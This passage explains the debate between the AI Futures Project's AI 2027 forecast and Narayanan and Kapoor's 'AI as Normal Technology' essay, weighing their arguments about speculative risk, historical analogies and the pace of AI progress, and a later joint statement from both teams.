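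The AI Futures Project wrongly says that Narayanan and Kapoor make no explicit policy recommendations, and takes them to mean that governments should pay little attention to speculative risks. The opening of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to catastrophes. A critic can still argue that these measures are too weak.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the danger of waiting for certainty with early 2020, when some people thought the case for a COVID-19 pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions. That one counterexample is enough to refute the rule that people should never act on a speculative risk. The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that most alarms are right, and it also mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. Its use of the pandemic is therefore consistent with Alexander's earlier criticism of using a single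 case to argue that AI is safe because coffee was.

The AI Futures Project's four examples of problems that people should have tackled sooner (climate change, US government debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing) are less relevant. They show that distant problems can be important, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection was that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have prepared for electricity or computers, because they could not foresee them. To answer this, the AI Futures Project would need examples of people who prepared successfully for a technology that did not yet exist. Narayanan and Kapoor in turn dismiss requests to describe 2035 or 2045 by saying that such scenarios are meaningful only within the other side's worldview, but they could give the same reply to someone whose forecast was correct.

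*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the thesis is correct. The critique then examines what it considers the essay's flaws, and its case depends on those.

Later in 2025, members of the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, describing both positions in terms that both teams accepted. The statement clears up at least one misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted their forecast of gradual automation with a single, sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself. According to the joint statement, *AI 2027* forecasts continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. An optimist who replies that progress has always been gradual therefore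 doesn't contradict that forecast, and would have to argue that progress won't accelerate.
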